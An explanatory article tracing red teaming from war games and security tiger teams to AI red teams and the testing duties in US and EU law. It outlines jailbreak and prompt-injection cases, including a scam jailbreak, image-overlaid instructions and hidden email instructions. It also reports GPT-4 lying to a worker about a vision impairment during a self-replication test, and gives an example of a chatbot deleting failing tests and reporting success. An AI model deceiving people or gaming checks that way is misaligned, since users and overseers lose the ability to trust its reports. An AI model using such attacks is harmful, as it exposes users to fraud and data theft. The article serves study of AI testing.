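# How corporate compliance demand is reshaping what counts as AI red teaming

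## What did red teaming mean before AI companies used the term?

Red teaming means testing a plan, an organisation or a system by having a group act as its adversary or challenge its assumptions. Military planners used the term first, and computer security specialists took it from them. AI companies now use it for deliberate attempts to make a model or product fail or do harm. Within a few years, the term has spread from these companies to laws, consultancies' brochures and job advertisements.

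As AI red teaming has spread, so has the complaint that much of its funding comes from companies that want protection against fines, lawsuits and bad press, and that their money has turned the practice away from the gravest dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons or AI systems that pursue aims nobody gave them. The claim is plausible, but other causes could have had the same effect. Chatbots put AI in front of the general public, and then agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer as well as talk) gave attackers something to hijack. Testers would have found new things to look for no matter who was paying.

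The meaning of "red teaming" matters because laws can require it, companies can promise it in contracts, and developers can cite it as evidence that a model is safe. One firm might spend an afternoon getting a chatbot to be rude while another spends months finding out whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen, and both could truthfully say that they had red-teamed their product. In 2023, thousands of people at the DEF CON hacker conference signed up to test eight language models by typing prompts at them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warned later that year that if regulators require red teaming without a common definition, they will probably leave the requirement "wide open for interpretation."

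### War games and devil's advocates

Accounts differ on where the "red" in "red teaming" came from. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) starts with Kriegsspiel, the tabletop war game that Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son devised for the Prussian army from 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Most Prussian soldiers wore blue, according to The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news service. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military during the Cold War, when the simulated enemy was the Soviet Union. The two accounts can both be right, because the phrase "red team" is much more recent than the red pieces.

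Red teaming centered on an opponent who tried to beat the plan. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) explains that war games test a plan against an enemy's moves, but a plan can win the game while resting on a false belief about allies, supplies or politics. Finding that kind of error requires someone who questions the plan's premises. The model for this role is the devil's advocate, the official the Catholic Church appointed to argue against candidates for sainthood.

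By 2003 the Pentagon's advisers used the term for both jobs. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board counted stand-ins for an enemy, devil's advocates and panels of independent judges as red teams because they all deliberately challenge the organisation that set them up. It called the Pentagon's record with them "mixed at best." It discussed one success at length, a Navy programme that had searched since the early 1970s for ways an enemy might threaten American missile submarines. That team had steady funding and access to the details, and it answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections. In another programme, at an air base in New Mexico, about six young engineers were given no classified information and asked to defeat missile defences with commercial electronics and standard tools. Some of what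 they built worked in flight tests, but the board could not tell whether the missile defence programme had changed much as a result.

Red teaming for show predates any corporate market for it. The military presented Millennium Challenge 2002, a large exercise, as an experiment in which the opposing force could fight with some freedom. The organisers controlled events too tightly for that, and the board judged the result "more demonstration than experiment." The board also warned that a bureaucracy can capture a red team, or that the team can capture itself by trying to guess what its sponsor really wants.

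Planning failures in Iraq pushed the US Army further towards using red teams as devil's advocates. In 2004 it founded a school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, to teach planners to find the bias and weak assumptions in their own work. Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The red team disputed the command's assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Gerber recalls that planners acknowledged the red team's argument but had no clear process for using it to change the plan and no duty to present it to decision-makers.

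Officers argued over the definition too. Armed Forces Journal's *Don't box in the red team* (2012) warned that independent red teams would disappear if official doctrine described red teaming mainly as a way to emulate an operating environment and its people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a broader note in 2016, which called for red teams to challenge assumptions and to sit apart from the intelligence staff "organizationally, physically, and intellectually," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*. The Army nevertheless closed its school in 2021. Many commands kept the teams that play the enemy and dropped those that examined the command's own reasoning. Gerber, a graduate of the Army's course and so hardly neutral, concludes that the phrase became "more branding than practice." Army doctrine, at least, still directs commanders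 to include red-team functions in their planning, according to *Maximize Your Returns*, an Army War College article.

### Into computer security

Computer security adopted the red team's role as a simulated enemy but mostly dropped its role as devil's advocate. The security problem began in the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one computer at once, so a secret file and a stranger's program could sit in the same memory. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe how the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, tried to bypass the controls on early machines on the government's behalf. They also quote Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), who told a 1967 conference that programs "must be considered to be hostile." He also said that somebody had to demonstrate the system's security to an authority with the power to approve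 it.

People who tested computer systems by breaking into them were called tiger teams. In 1972, a panel under the computer consultant James Anderson told the US Air Force that every tiger team that had tried to get past an existing system's controls had succeeded. *Keep telling yourself* reports that a later red team at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research laboratory, carried out successful attacks, some real and some mock, on 35 out of 35 information systems in two years, all at the customers' invitation. When attackers always succeed, their success rate is less informative than what the owner does next. Anderson's panel thought that patching the holes was probably futile and proposed an $8 million research programme to design secure systems from the inside out.

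Before the Pentagon exercise Eligible Receiver 97, technicians kept detecting break-ins to US military networks, but few senior officers cared, according to Slate's *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016). Kenneth Minihan, the NSA's director, proposed the exercise, a real attack on those networks, to get their attention. The NSA's red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that published records of the exercise, says it led directly to the organisation that became US Cyber Command.

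The security version kept the adversary but carried out real attacks, where war games had only simulated them. It was also narrower in scope, since a tiger team tested whether it could get in, while Central Command's red team had examined whether a plan made sense.

### Red team exercises and penetration tests

In security, a red team exercise is broader than a penetration test, which is a bounded search for technical weaknesses in a computer system. If a bank orders a penetration test, the testers receive a list of machines and perhaps two weeks to examine them, then report the weaknesses to fix. If the bank orders a red team exercise, the team gets a goal, such as reaching the payments system, and may try most routes a thief would try, including sending a clerk a fake email or entering through the back door in a borrowed uniform. The bank's security staff usually don't know the team is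 coming, so the exercise also tests how well they respond. WTOP's *America 250* (2026) includes this aim in its account of the official US definition.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make much the same distinction in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), describing a red team as one that examines an organisation's technology, people and procedures together. They conducted 26 interviews and observed three public AI red-teaming events. One interviewee, a security practitioner they call Will, said the job "was to tell you that you needed to have a risk assessment."

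By that standard much of what AI companies call red teaming is neither a red team exercise nor a penetration test. Typing prompts at a chatbot until it misbehaves involves no break-in and no defenders to surprise, and CSET noted that some experts thought it closer to stress testing. Practitioners fell out over this early. Gavin, another of the interviewees, said in August 2023 that security people get "really salty" when work on fairness or ethics carries the name. Majumdar and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry, that testers look too hard at the model and too little at the people and organisations around it, and Singh and colleagues share it. (Their agreement counts for a little less than it seems to, because both groups include members of the same body, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance.)

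The timing of these changes complicates the complaint about corporate money. Computer security had already narrowed the military idea of red teaming, and AI developers had changed it again, before most of the AI laws that companies now have to satisfy were passed.

### Kinds of risk

Testers can look for very different harms under the one name. The table gives the main kinds, each with a chatbot as the example.

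| Kind of risk | What it means | A chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Very large harm, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over AI | A chatbot supplies the missing steps for growing and spreading a deadly virus |
| Misalignment | An AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend, without an attacker causing it | A user asks for a repair to a program; the chatbot deletes the tests that the program fails and reports success |
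| Misuse | A person uses an AI system to do harm | A fraudster has a chatbot write thousands of personal-sounding scam emails |
| Security | An attacker gets at the system, its data or its users | An email contains a hidden instruction, and the chatbot that summarises it sends the user's files to a stranger |
| Reputational | The system's output embarrasses the company that runs it | A shop's chatbot insults a customer, who posts the screenshot |
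| Legal | The company faces fines, lawsuits or lost contracts because of what the system does | An airline's chatbot makes an incorrect claim to a customer, and the airline is liable for it |

The airline example is real. Gillespie and colleagues cite the 2024 ruling against Air Canada.

These kinds overlap because they describe different aspects of a failure. "Catastrophic" describes the size of the harm, while misuse, misalignment and security describe how it happens, and reputational and legal risk describe the consequences for the company. For example, using a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse) to get weapons advice from a chatbot is misuse. It may also be catastrophic if the advice works, and it embarrasses the company if a journalist reports it. A company that cares only about its reputation might therefore still pay for tests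 that bear on catastrophic risk. Misalignment seems more likely to be neglected, since a system that quietly does the wrong thing may leave little for a journalist to report.

Chatbots also raised companies' reputational risk before any law did, because their output comes from the company's own model, unlike the user posts that social media companies police. Sam, who works on responsible AI and spoke to Singh and colleagues in 2023, wanted a higher standard for chatbot output because people may think the company is speaking.

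### Who asks for the test

Compliance demand is demand for testing that comes from a company's need to show someone else that it tested. That someone may be a regulator who wants records, a business customer who asks in a procurement questionnaire how a supplier tests its product, an insurer deciding whether to cover a risk, an auditor checking the company against a standard, or a court judging whether the company took reasonable care.

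Wanting a product that works is a separate motive. Gillespie and colleagues mention business clients who ask for customer service chatbots that don't make things up, and such buyers would want the tests even if nobody asked to see them. One purchase can serve both purposes, so the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. They also suggest that smaller companies that can't afford their own red teams may hire specialist firms to settle worries about liability and regulation. This is an informed guess by four Microsoft researchers, who say their essay isn't based on a particular empirical study.

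Compliance demand can still lead to serious testing. The approving authority Peters had in mind for the armed services in 1967 was a security officer, who had good reason to worry about spies. When someone demands proof, testing tends to focus on what that person fears, which may be a lawsuit but could also be an epidemic.

The Defense Science Board treated a red team as one element in a process. The other elements were whom the team reports to, how it deals with the people whose work it challenges, and what the organisation does with its findings. For AI, four questions cover most of the same ground:

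- What do the testers attack?
- Which harm do they look for?
- Who reads the result?
- What happens after a failure?

Suppose two teams each get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. One team reports to executives, who delay the model's release until engineers fix the fault. The other team's finding goes into a document that the sales department sends to customers who ask about red teaming, and the model ships on schedule. The target and the harm are the same, but the readers and the consequences differ. The harm can also change while the readers and consequences stay the same, as when executives who used to read reports about weapons and order repairs now do so for reports about rude answers.

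## What were the first AI red teams looking for?

The first AI red teams looked mostly for security holes, offensive text and leaked personal data. Some early testers worried a great deal about catastrophe, but their methods were better at finding offensive text. Tests of whether a model would help with weapons or might escape human control became prominent with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

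### The 2018 proposal

More than four years before ChatGPT was released, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) urged AI developers to take up red teaming. The report grew out of an Oxford workshop, and its 26 authors included academics, security researchers and OpenAI staff. It covered ways people might use AI to harm others within about five years. Criminals might automate the research behind convincing phishing emails and so target many more people, attackers might fly swarms of tiny drones, and authoritarian governments might use AI for surveillance and propaganda.

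*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* proposed borrowing methods that computer security already used to prepare for attackers, and red teaming came first on its list. The paper described red teaming as especially suited to two subjects. The first was the use of AI in cyberattacks and cyber defence, where a staged attack could show how much skill a real one would take. The second was adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, such as a photograph with tiny changes that make image-recognition software mistake one object for another. Researchers had written many papers on such inputs, but the systematic testing of AI systems in real use had "only just begun."

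All of this concerned misuse and security. The report left accidents to the separate field of AI safety and noted that unintended problems such as algorithmic bias had already received more attention. Misalignment and chatbots that insult customers were outside its scope, although it said red teaming would probably help with AI more broadly.

Brundage and colleagues also asked who should run these exercises and what would motivate them. Compliance demand later became one such motive. Some participants in Oxford were already worried about reputation. They feared that researchers would avoid the whole subject because a link with malicious use might tarnish their field and reduce its funding.

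### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft's AI red team began in 2018, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a paper by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at the company. The team grew out of Microsoft's existing red teams and at first did similar work. Members looked for ordinary security holes and for evasion attacks on older machine-learning models, in which an attacker adjusts an input until the model misjudges it. For example, a fraudster might stretch or crop the logo on a fake login page until the phishing filter lets the page through. In 2021 the team still worked mainly on application security.

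Chatbots changed what the team looked for. Microsoft released Bing Chat, which put a language model into its search engine, in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Products that reply in free-form text, images or speech can produce hate speech, encouragement to self-harm or instructions for a crime, so the team increasingly tested for such content. Microsoft calls these "responsible AI" harms. The team also kept testing security, partly because the new assistants could reach files, databases and tools that an attacker might turn against the user. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. That was too many to test entirely by hand, so the team built PyRIT, a free tool that writes variations on a prompt, runs attacks and scores the replies.

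The new harms also required expertise that security teams don't usually have. Language models could judge whether a reply contained hate speech, but they were less reliable at assessing content about medicine, cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In several operations, the team asked specialists to assess content it could not. It also worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how a chatbot treats someone in distress.

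The team's threat model, its standard way of describing an attack, has five parts: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness these exploit, and the impact. In one operation, the system was an advanced language model and the actor was a scammer. The testers wrote a jailbreak that told the model nobody would be harmed and gave it persuasion tactics. They then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The weakness was poor safety training, and the impact was a system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim and persuade them to hand over money.

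The actor can also be an ordinary user. In another operation, testers played people who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves. In a third, they asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand to see which gender appeared in each job. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when an attacker extracts it. This approach is far from the red team's role as a stand-in for the enemy, but it lets red teaming cover failures that no enemy causes, such as misalignment.

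The other two cases in the paper are closer to traditional security testing. Testers overlaid malicious instructions on an image and got past a model that usually refused the same requests in text. They also found that an outdated component in a video-processing application would let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal resources with a doctored file, a type of vulnerability that long predates generative AI.

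Most of the team's eight lessons are about where to focus effort. Testers should start from the damage a system could do, which depends on its capabilities and where people use it. The same model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with short stories, and a small model that knows little about weapons may not need a weapons test at all. Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and real attackers prefer them. Fixed sets of test questions measure harms that are already defined, while red teamers can discover new ones. Testers can search more widely with automation, but people still have to decide what matters. The work never ends because no model is unbreakable, so the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

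None of the five cases is catastrophic in the sense used here, although an automated scam system running at scale could do serious harm. The paper mentions weapons as a subject for specialists. It lists how to test for dangerous capabilities such as deception and replication as an open question, even though the team had six years' experience and had worked on more than 100 products.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the team widened its scope because AI systems gained new abilities and Microsoft's investment produced many more products to test. They mention regulation mainly as a way to make attacks more expensive. As Microsoft employees, they would be unlikely to list fear of lawsuits as a motive. The team also defined its content harms with the company's Office of Responsible AI to fit a company standard, so corporate policy clearly helped to set the categories. Even so, the work expanded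 from security into content, and nothing in the paper suggests that the team had an earlier programme on catastrophic risk to give up.

### The language-model studies of 2022

Microsoft's team tested products, but much of the method for red-teaming language models came from research laboratories. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft took down in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight." The researchers, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wanted to catch such oversights before the public did, and to catch more of them than human testers could.

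In their method, one language model writes questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier (a model trained to recognise a particular kind of text) flags the bad answers. The chatbot was a version of DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The first model wrote half a million questions, given only the opening of a list of questions to ask someone. About 3.7 per cent of the questions, or 18,444, drew an offensive reply.

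Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the chatbot gave an offensive answer. The success rate rose above 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions now contained the word "invisible," usually in some form of "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Repeating what works is a persistent problem in automated red teaming, because it produces more failures but less variety among them.

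With similar tools, the researchers found 1,709 replies that copied at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. When they generated 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 replies contained a phone number, and some of these were real helplines that the chatbot gave in the wrong context. They also compared how the chatbot talked about different groups of people and found it was often offensive about white men and favourable about Jains, which they attributed to the wording of its instructions. They did not test for help with weapons or cyberattacks, or for loss of control.

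The method partly explains the gap. Other researchers had already collected thousands of conversations in which paid workers provoked chatbots, so Perez and colleagues had data to train a detector of offensive replies. Phone numbers can be found with a simple pattern search. But Perez and colleagues pointed out that a classifier for hate speech won't catch misinformation, and a detector that could tell a working recipe for a pathogen from a useless one would have been much harder to build.

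In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic used people as attackers. Two of the team, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had also co-written the 2018 report on malicious use. They hired 324 American crowdworkers, most of whom earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and told them to get an AI assistant to "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things." At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch a failure and gave Anthropic data for training another model to score replies for harmfulness.

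The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model;
- the same model with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless;
- a version that drafted 16 replies and showed the two that scored as least harmful;
- a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns to produce replies that score well against people's preferences.

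The version trained on human feedback became harder to attack as it grew, while the others showed no clear trend with size. The version that filtered its drafts was the hardest to attack at any size, though often because its answers were evasive.

Reviewers then labelled a sample of 1,000 conversations by subject. The five most common labels were discrimination and injustice; hate speech and offensive language; violence and incitement; non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying or cheating; and bullying and harassment. Terrorism and organised crime was among the less common labels. Some workers asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, but the researchers could not tell whether the answers would work. They also found no attacks that asked for malicious code, even though the models' training data included code.

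These figures describe what the crowdworkers thought to try, and they were paid by the task, which favoured quick attacks. Some workers repeatedly asked for an insulting term, changing only the group and the first letter. About 50 people produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, even when the subject was plain rudeness. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that specialist organisations could cover subjects the crowdworkers didn't know enough about.

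In both studies, much of what the testers found was offensive content. They also found private data and advice on wrongdoing, but catastrophic harm was absent or marginal. Compliance demand probably doesn't explain this, because neither set of models was on sale to corporate customers, and Perez held a fellowship partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports research on catastrophic AI risk. Reputation was a factor, though. Tay was a public relations disaster, and although Anthropic published its attacks, one of the drawbacks it listed when deciding was that people might pick out nasty examples and cause "negative press."

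### GPT-4 and the search for dangerous abilities

OpenAI brought in the kind of specialists that the crowdworker study had lacked. According to its *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks, the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and engaged more than 50. Their fields included fairness, law, education, healthcare, chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The company explored 12 areas of risk, including invented facts, hate speech, bias, weapons, cyberattacks and "risky emergent behaviors."

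The weapons testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, then compared how long the research took. In some cases GPT-4 saved several hours with no loss of accuracy. But the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI concluded that the model could help people without scientific training find and understand public information, but that it was not enough by itself to give someone a weapon, since an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment. These results come from a 2022 model and do not show what current models can do.

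The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. To do this fully, a model would have to get money, rent servers and start new copies of itself on them. OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions, but ARC couldn't fine-tune them (train them further). ARC found them "ineffective" at the task, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The released version could keep more text in memory and was better at solving problems. Limits in both areas had helped hold the earlier versions back, so the result didn't show whether the released version could do the task.

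In a famous episode from this test, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and it told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker believed it and solved the puzzle. Retellings can make the model sound more independent than it was. ARC's fuller account shows that people helped it a lot, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

ARC's test bears only indirectly on misalignment. It measured whether a model could replicate if something led it to try, whereas misalignment concerns whether a model would try when nobody wanted it to. A model could have worrying tendencies but be too incompetent to replicate, or be able to replicate but have no such tendencies. Still, this was a red team exercise about loss of control, which neither of the 2022 studies had attempted.

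Red teams still looked for offensive content. OpenAI published outputs from an early version of GPT-4 that included ideas for killing as many people as possible with one dollar and jokes about a Muslim man in a wheelchair. The released version refused both requests. OpenAI used automated tests to compare successive versions of the model on content such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, while experts explored the less familiar dangers by hand. So OpenAI regularly measured the harms that were easiest to count, much as DeepMind had.

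OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding testers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. It also acknowledged that the term "red team" was causing confusion, because much of the work was stress testing, a search for unusual cases in which the model fails. The company said it was moving to clearer terminology, partly to avoid "false assurances," but it kept "red team" in the document because its collaborators already used the term.

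### DEF CON, August 2023

Five months after GPT-4's release, the public exercise at DEF CON was open to anyone willing to queue. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people attacked models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Participants chose from 21 challenges and scored points for success. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides, gives the number of conversations for each of the challenges, which the table groups by type of failure.

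| Kind of failure | Examples of challenges | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or contradictory statements | Wrong arithmetic, an invented law, defamation of a real person | 5,957 | 34% |
| Privacy and security | A hidden credit card number, bad password advice, instructions for spying on someone | 5,447 | 31% |
| Bias and excuses for abuse | Stereotypes, ranking groups by worth, defending child marriage | 2,213 | 13% |
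| False claims about itself | Claiming to be human or a licensed therapist | 2,117 | 12% |
| Any harmful reply by a set route | A known trick, a new trick, or a switch of language | 1,735 | 10% |

False statements and security problems took up almost two thirds of the conversations, while bias and excuses for abuse took up about an eighth. The most popular task was to make a model reveal a credit card number. None of the 21 challenges concerned weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

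Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 attempts participants submitted. According to ITPro Today's summary of the organisers' later report, the chatbots were hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into error. The format probably explains this difference as much as the models do. With a time limit and a scoreboard, sensible players look for failures they can produce quickly, and it is easier to get a model to make an arithmetic mistake than to break a rule.

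The government influenced the choice of harms. The organisers matched every challenge to principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document from 2022 that covers issues such as privacy and discrimination. The White House supported the event, and its science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, spent an hour trying the challenges. A policy text can therefore shape what testers look for even without legal force, though this wasn't compliance demand, since no participating company had to show a regulator that it had taken part. There was also a practical reason to leave out the worst dangers, since searching for instructions on growing a pathogen is unsuitable for a hall full of strangers.

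Participants in the next year's exercise instead examined a single model and focused on how to report its flaws properly, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). The paper found that the field had gained some clarity since CSET's 2023 warning about definitions, but that people still disagreed about how to red-team and what good it could do.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared six exercises to see what they had in common. The six were the exercises on Gopher, GPT-4 and an early Claude, the DEF CON event, Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat, and Anthropic's testing of Claude 2 for national security risks. The researchers could study only what organisers had disclosed. Anthropic, for example, withheld the details of its national security findings as too sensitive to release.

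Different kinds of testers found different failures. Crowds had little time and went for easy failures, so harder subjects could go completely untested. Experts sometimes had months and went deeper, but in the subjects the company had chosen them for. Language models could generate far more questions than either group, but DeepMind's study relied on classifiers that recognised only certain kinds of offence. Microsoft also used the term "red teaming" for some of the early work on Bing Chat that was closer to open-ended exploration of what the underlying model could do.

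Every exercise found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest this is because internal teams have a conflict of interest and may never recommend stopping a release, while outside teams may recommend it but usually lack the power to make it happen. The releases don't prove that the tests were for show, since a developer that can fix a fault has less reason to cancel a product. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4 to refuse many of the requests its testers had used. But developers often disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether enough had been fixed.

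Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 papers on red teaming and jailbreaks, and sorted them by type of risk. They called a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about what it is or how bad it is, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if everyone would agree that a system should never do it, as with leaking private information or writing phishing emails. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt with dissentive risks, 19 with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither. They thought too much effort went into dissentive risks, because those outputs may be acceptable in some contexts.

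Those numbers don't prove that researchers focused on embarrassing outputs over dangerous ones, because the categories don't separate the two. The dissentive group includes requests for bomb-making instructions and for a step-by-step plan to destroy humanity. The consentive group includes leaked training data, which may be only a legal problem. Researchers also often ask about bombs to check whether a model's refusals hold, even though the answer is in public sources. The survey therefore doesn't show how much work went into catastrophic risk.

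Early papers on AI red teaming give good evidence that the term had no shared meaning. They described hand-written prompts, automated attacks, computer searches for weak spots and the deliberate corruption of training data. They differed on what an attacker could do, whose values should decide which answers were harmful and who should do the testing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the term eight times and left most of these questions open. Feffer and colleagues warned that treating red teaming as a cure for every possible risk came close to "security theater," which reassures people without protecting them.

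This history makes the complaint about corporate money harder to prove, because the answer depends on the baseline. The later attention to rude and biased chatbots looks like a diversion from attackers and weapons when compared with the 2018 proposal, but like a continuation of the studies of 2022. Compared with those studies, GPT-4's testing in 2022 and 2023 was a move towards graver risks. Reputational harm was part of this history from the start, in Tay's tweets and Anthropic's worry about the press. A company that began red teaming in 2024 by testing its chatbot for insults had no earlier tests for pathogen risks to abandon. To show a real shift, a critic would need to find organisations that stopped testing for catastrophic risk, or money and skilled people that moved from that work to something else.

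## What must frontier developers test for by law?

Laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, deal mainly with catastrophic risks, especially weapons, cyberattacks and, in most cases, AI that escapes human control. They usually call the testing "evaluation" or "assessment." Those that mention red teaming tend to list it as one example of how to test.

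### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 less than three months after the DEF CON exercise. Its official text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines AI red teaming broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities." Its examples of such flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. Nearly every exercise described so far would fit this definition, from Microsoft's tests of an image generator to the hunt for a credit card number at DEF CON.

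The list of results that developers had to give the government was much shorter. Until federal guidance on red teaming was ready, a company had to report what its red teams had found on four subjects:

- help for non-state groups in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons;
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them;
- the use of software or tools to "influence real or virtual events";
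- the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself.

The list omits bias, even though the definition includes discriminatory outputs. It also omits chemical and nuclear weapons. The third item is vague enough to cover either propaganda or an AI agent that operates machinery.

The duty fell on developers of "dual-use foundation models," which the order described as broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that could carry out powerful cyberattacks, evade human control by deception, or help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. In practice, developers had to report if a model's training passed an interim threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

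The order did not require any company to run tests. The interim list applied to "any red-team testing that the company has conducted," so a developer that had never tested its model on pathogens had nothing to report about them. The drafters also seem to have based the list on tests that AI laboratories were already running, since the testing of GPT-4 had covered at least three of the four subjects.

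President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). This removed the federal definition and the requirement that developers share their test results with federal officials. Developers could still choose what to test for, as they could under the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it.

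### NIST's generative AI profile

The order had also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, to write the red-teaming guidance that would replace the interim list. The US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up, published a draft on dual-use models in 2024 that dealt mainly with deliberate misuse. It was still a draft when Trump rescinded the order.

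Another task under the order produced NIST's generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which remained in place after the order ended. The profile, also called AI 600-1, accompanies an earlier voluntary framework of the same name. It is for organisations in any industry that build or buy AI.

The profile lists twelve risks, starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The others include invented facts, hateful content, leaks of personal data, bias, copyright infringement, environmental damage and users' emotional attachment to chatbots. Loss of control is not on the list. NIST restricted the profile to risks with an "existing empirical evidence base" and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. On biological weapons, it cited studies that found chatbots gave attackers little more help than a search engine.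 Those studies tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

Restricting the list to demonstrated risks keeps companies from testing for imaginary ones, but it also gives a company that follows the profile less reason to look for dangers that nobody has yet shown to exist. Testers usually get evidence of a new danger by looking for it. In 2024 the restriction put misalignment at a disadvantage compared with bias, which had years of published evidence.

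NIST's passage on red teaming, in an appendix, is more about who should test than what they should look for. It describes four kinds of team: members of the public, specialists, a mixture of the two, and people who test with the help of an AI system. NIST recommends that testers have varied backgrounds and know the subject, and that the results be analyzed further before anyone bases a decision on them. A shop could follow this advice by asking customers to try to make its chatbot rude, and an AI laboratory could follow it by asking virologists to seek its model's help with a pathogen.

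Companies can still use the profile, because Trump's action did not withdraw it. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), published in March, maps the profile to the framework's catalogue of security and privacy measures for organisations. A compliance officer can use the mapping to show an auditor which measure addresses which part of NIST's advice. The mapping suggests there is demand for such evidence, but it doesn't show how many companies use the profile or whether it improves their testing.

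### The EU's duty to test

The European Union made testing itself compulsory. Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* has required providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing," to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American order. Providers that fail in these duties can be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

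The EU AI Act mentions red teaming in *Annex XI*, which lists the technical documents that providers must draw up, but not in Article 55. Where applicable, providers must describe in detail their arrangements for "adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)." The Act's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, adds that providers should evaluate a model particularly before first putting it on the market, and that the testers may be their own staff or independent outsiders.

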